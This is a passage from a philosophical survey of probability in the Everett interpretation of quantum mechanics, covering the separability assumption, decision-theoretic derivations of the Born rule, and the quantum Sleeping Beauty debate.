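### Is the separability assumption justified?

According to *In Defence of Branch Counting in an Everettian Multiverse*, the right credence in an outcome is, at first sight, the proportion of branches in which it occurs. A defender of counting can also cite the Dr. Evil case. If his enemies make a second duplicate of him, his credence in being the original should fall from ½ to ⅓, although nothing in his room has changed. Sebens and Carroll therefore do not apply their general principle to changes that create copies elsewhere. But Bob's measurement also adds a copy of Alice. They reply that if Dr. Evil ignored the change, he would have no credence left for the new duplicate,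 whereas Alice can divide her credence in "up" between the two new branches. They concede that this does not remove all doubt about the principle, and they call their derivation provisional.

Dawid and Friederich (2019) argue in *Epistemic separability and Everettian branches* that the quantum principle is not a special case of the plausible general one, and that its only support is the success of quantum mechanics, including the success of the Born rule. If they are right, the derivation starts from something close to its conclusion. Sebens and Carroll concede so much that this objection is hard to dismiss.

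Gao (2025), in *Global Branching and Everettian Probability*, objects to the picture in which everything branches at once. On this picture, when two entangled particles are far apart, each copy of a distant observer such as Bob has a definite local state that does not contain the amplitudes, so Bob lacks the information needed to apply the Born rule. Sebens and Carroll keep the weights when they describe a set of branches, but Gao questions whether they are entitled to them.

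Adlam and Barandes argue against the whole approach. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43 percent is a fraction. It becomes the probability of drawing red only when someone draws a marble in a way that doesn't favour any colour. In Everett's theory every branch exists and nothing draws one, so they see no reason for a symmetry among the branches to fix anyone's credence. They expect the argument to apply to self-locating probabilities generally, so accepting it would also undermine the equal credences that both Elga and David Lewis give to Beauty's two tails wakings.

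Other critics argue that the use of decoherence is circular. Branches never separate perfectly, and ignoring the remaining interference because its weight is tiny seems to assume that low weight means low probability. Steeger and Read respond by starting from the conditions under which branches are isolated, which Everettians should regard as certain, and use them to reconcile the rival derivations. Even a successful reply wouldn't derive the Born rule from standard quantum mechanics alone, since, as *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) notes, every existing derivation adds some assumption.

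### Caring about successors by weight

The physicist David Deutsch began a different approach in 1999, which Wallace developed. They ask what a rational agent would prefer if she knew that all the outcomes will happen. Suppose up and down have equal weights, and Alice can choose whether her successor gets a prize on up or on down. After handing over the prize, someone erases all record of the spin. Either bet leaves one branch with a prize and one without, each with weight ½, so she has no reason to prefer one to the other. For unequal weights, Wallace needs the premise that Alice doesn't mind a branch splitting if all her successors on it get the same thing. This premise plays much the same role as separability.

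The philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Papineau conclude that Alice's probabilities measure how much she cares about each successor compared with the others, and need not express uncertainty. On this view, a 2/3 probability of up means that the successor who sees up counts twice as much in her decisions as the one who sees down.

This resembles the choice between adding and averaging the gains of copies, but weighting the branches gives different answers. In an example from Sebens and Carroll, Alice can pay $20 before the first measurement for a bet that returns $50 on down and nothing on up. Up and down again have equal weights, and Bob measures his particle if the result is up.

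| How Alice values her successors' gains | Value with two branches | Value after Bob's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| By branch weight | $5 | $5 |
| Average per successor | $5 | −$3.33 |
| Sum over successors | $10 | −$10 |

In Bostrom's incubator, adding and averaging are both reasonable preferences. Deutsch and Wallace make the stronger claim that caring about branches in proportion to their weight is the only rational option. The lack of a definite number of branches helps them because it rules out both adding and averaging, but it doesn't rule out every other preference. For example, Sebens and Carroll cite Huw Price's suggestion that someone might want no copy anywhere to have a truly miserable life, even on a branch of very low weight.

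Adlam and Barandes ask why anyone should accept the principles of rationality in these proofs. The usual answer is that people who follow them will probably do better, but an Everettian can't say "probably" before justifying the treatment of branch weights as probabilities. Some of Alice's successors will violate every principle and still do well. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after the *Seinfeld* character who succeeds by doing the opposite of what seems sensible. Dutch book arguments don't help either, because on some branches the bookmaker unexpectedly lets Alice keep her money, so her loss isn't certain. This is a good objection to the claim that rationality alone yields the Born rule. It has less force against someone who openly postulates that agents should care about their successors in proportion to branch weight, although Adlam and Barandes complain that such a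 person can't give a sceptic any reason to accept the postulate.

An account based on caring also has to explain why laboratory results support quantum mechanics if every possible result occurs somewhere. In *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, Greaves separates this epistemic problem from the practical problem of how to act, and argues that solving the practical problem also solves the epistemic one. For Sebens and Carroll, the evidence is the easier problem, because a scientist needs probabilities only in the moment before seeing a result, when Alice is uncertain.

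### Choosing before the measurement

Alice has to accept or refuse the $20 bet before the measurement, when she isn't uncertain about anything. Sebens and Carroll argue that she should accept because all her successors, after the branching but before they look at the result, will wish she had. Each will then have credence ½ in down and an expected gain of $5 from the bet.

They list three weaknesses in this argument. First, it needs a principle that earlier choices should match later wishes, and they reject the versions others have proposed because those versions class reasonable people as unreasonable in cases of duplication. Second, it assumes that each successor cares only about its own branch. Third, it doesn't directly cover an observer who sees the result at the moment of branching. For that observer, they imagine a delay between branching and seeing the result, shrink it to zero, and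 argue that the right choice wouldn't suddenly change when the delay reaches zero.

The first weakness is the most serious, because a selfish person's wishes can change when she is copied. Caring by weight avoids this problem, since Alice can care about her successors before they exist.

Another option is to place the uncertainty before the measurement. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) describes a view in which a person is a whole history. Many histories share the same past, so Alice can already wonder which of them is hers. If a person exists only at a single moment, this uncertainty vanishes. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) says that, with such uncertainty, almost all our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, would be about where we are among the branches.

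Ridley also relies on worlds that extend through time, but rejects the existing derivations of the Born rule because they depend on probability theory. He proposes a version of quantum mechanics that treats both directions of time alike. In it, he finds the rule's mathematical form as a recurring pattern in the wave function, and he spreads credence over the region that the pattern occupies. Adlam and Barandes allow that talk of whole histories might make sense of Alice's uncertainty, but point out that this alone doesn't show that she should quantify it by the Born rule.

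### Quantum Sleeping Beauty

Peter Lewis (2006), in *Quantum Sleeping Beauty*, argues that anyone who accepts Everett's interpretation must be a halver. He begins with a Beauty who knows that she will wake on both Monday and Tuesday, with her memory erased in between. Her experience branches like that of an observer who wears a blindfold during a measurement. Everettians say that, before the measurement, the observer should treat each outcome as having probability ½, although both will happen. By the same reasoning, Beauty on Sunday should act as if a coin toss will decide whether she wakes on Monday or Tuesday. In the full problem, she should act as if she will wake exactly once whether the coin lands heads or tails, so Lewis concludes that waking is no evidence for tails.

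In *A thirder and an Everettian*, Papineau and Durà-Vilà reply that only the measurement creates branches of reality. Beauty's two wakings lie on one branch, so on Sunday she should be certain that both will happen. Lewis responds that the agent's evidence has the same structure in both cases. In *Reply to Lewis*, they answer that credences should follow objective probabilities, which in Everett's theory are branch weights, and that Beauty's two days have no separate weights to follow. This reply is sound for those who take weights as objective probabilities or as a measure of how much to care about each branch. It fits less well with Vaidman's account, which starts from the uncertainty of successors who, like Beauty, don't know where they are.

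Groisman, Hallakoun and Vaidman (2013), in *The measure of existence of a quantum world*, use branch weights to get a credence of 1/3 in heads for Beauty, and Sebens and Carroll adopt essentially the same rule. It is the thirder rule with branch weights in place of the coin's ordinary probabilities. Each waking gets the weight of its branch, and dividing by the total gives its credence. If a quantum measurement replaces the coin, the Monday waking on heads and the two wakings on tails each have weight 1/2, so heads gets 1/3. If a second measurement after tails selects a single day for her to wake, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so heads gets 1/2. Sebens and Carroll can therefore accept Lewis's answer of 1/2 for two successive measurements and reject it for Beauty.

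In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Jiaxuan Zhang (2026) defends 1/2 in both the quantum and the ordinary problem. He argues that the weight of 1/2 belongs to the tails world as a whole, so the two wakings in that world must share it, and that Groisman and colleagues are wrong to rescale numbers that already add up to 1. But halvers and thirders disagree about whether the wakings in one world share its probability, and the Born rule doesn't settle this because it gives weights only to branches and not to the moments within them.

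The dispute also affects how strongly experiments support Everett. If thirders favour theories with more observers in their position, any result might seem to support many worlds, since the theory guarantees that someone sees it. Bradley, in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, argues that halvers can avoid this easy confirmation and thirders can't. Alastair Wilson replied that the analogy between Beauty and Everett fails, but Bradley denies this. A thirder could count each successor at its branch weight. Because the weights add up to 1, many worlds would then gain no support just from having more observers, but this works only if the weights already have the role that the derivations try to secure for them.
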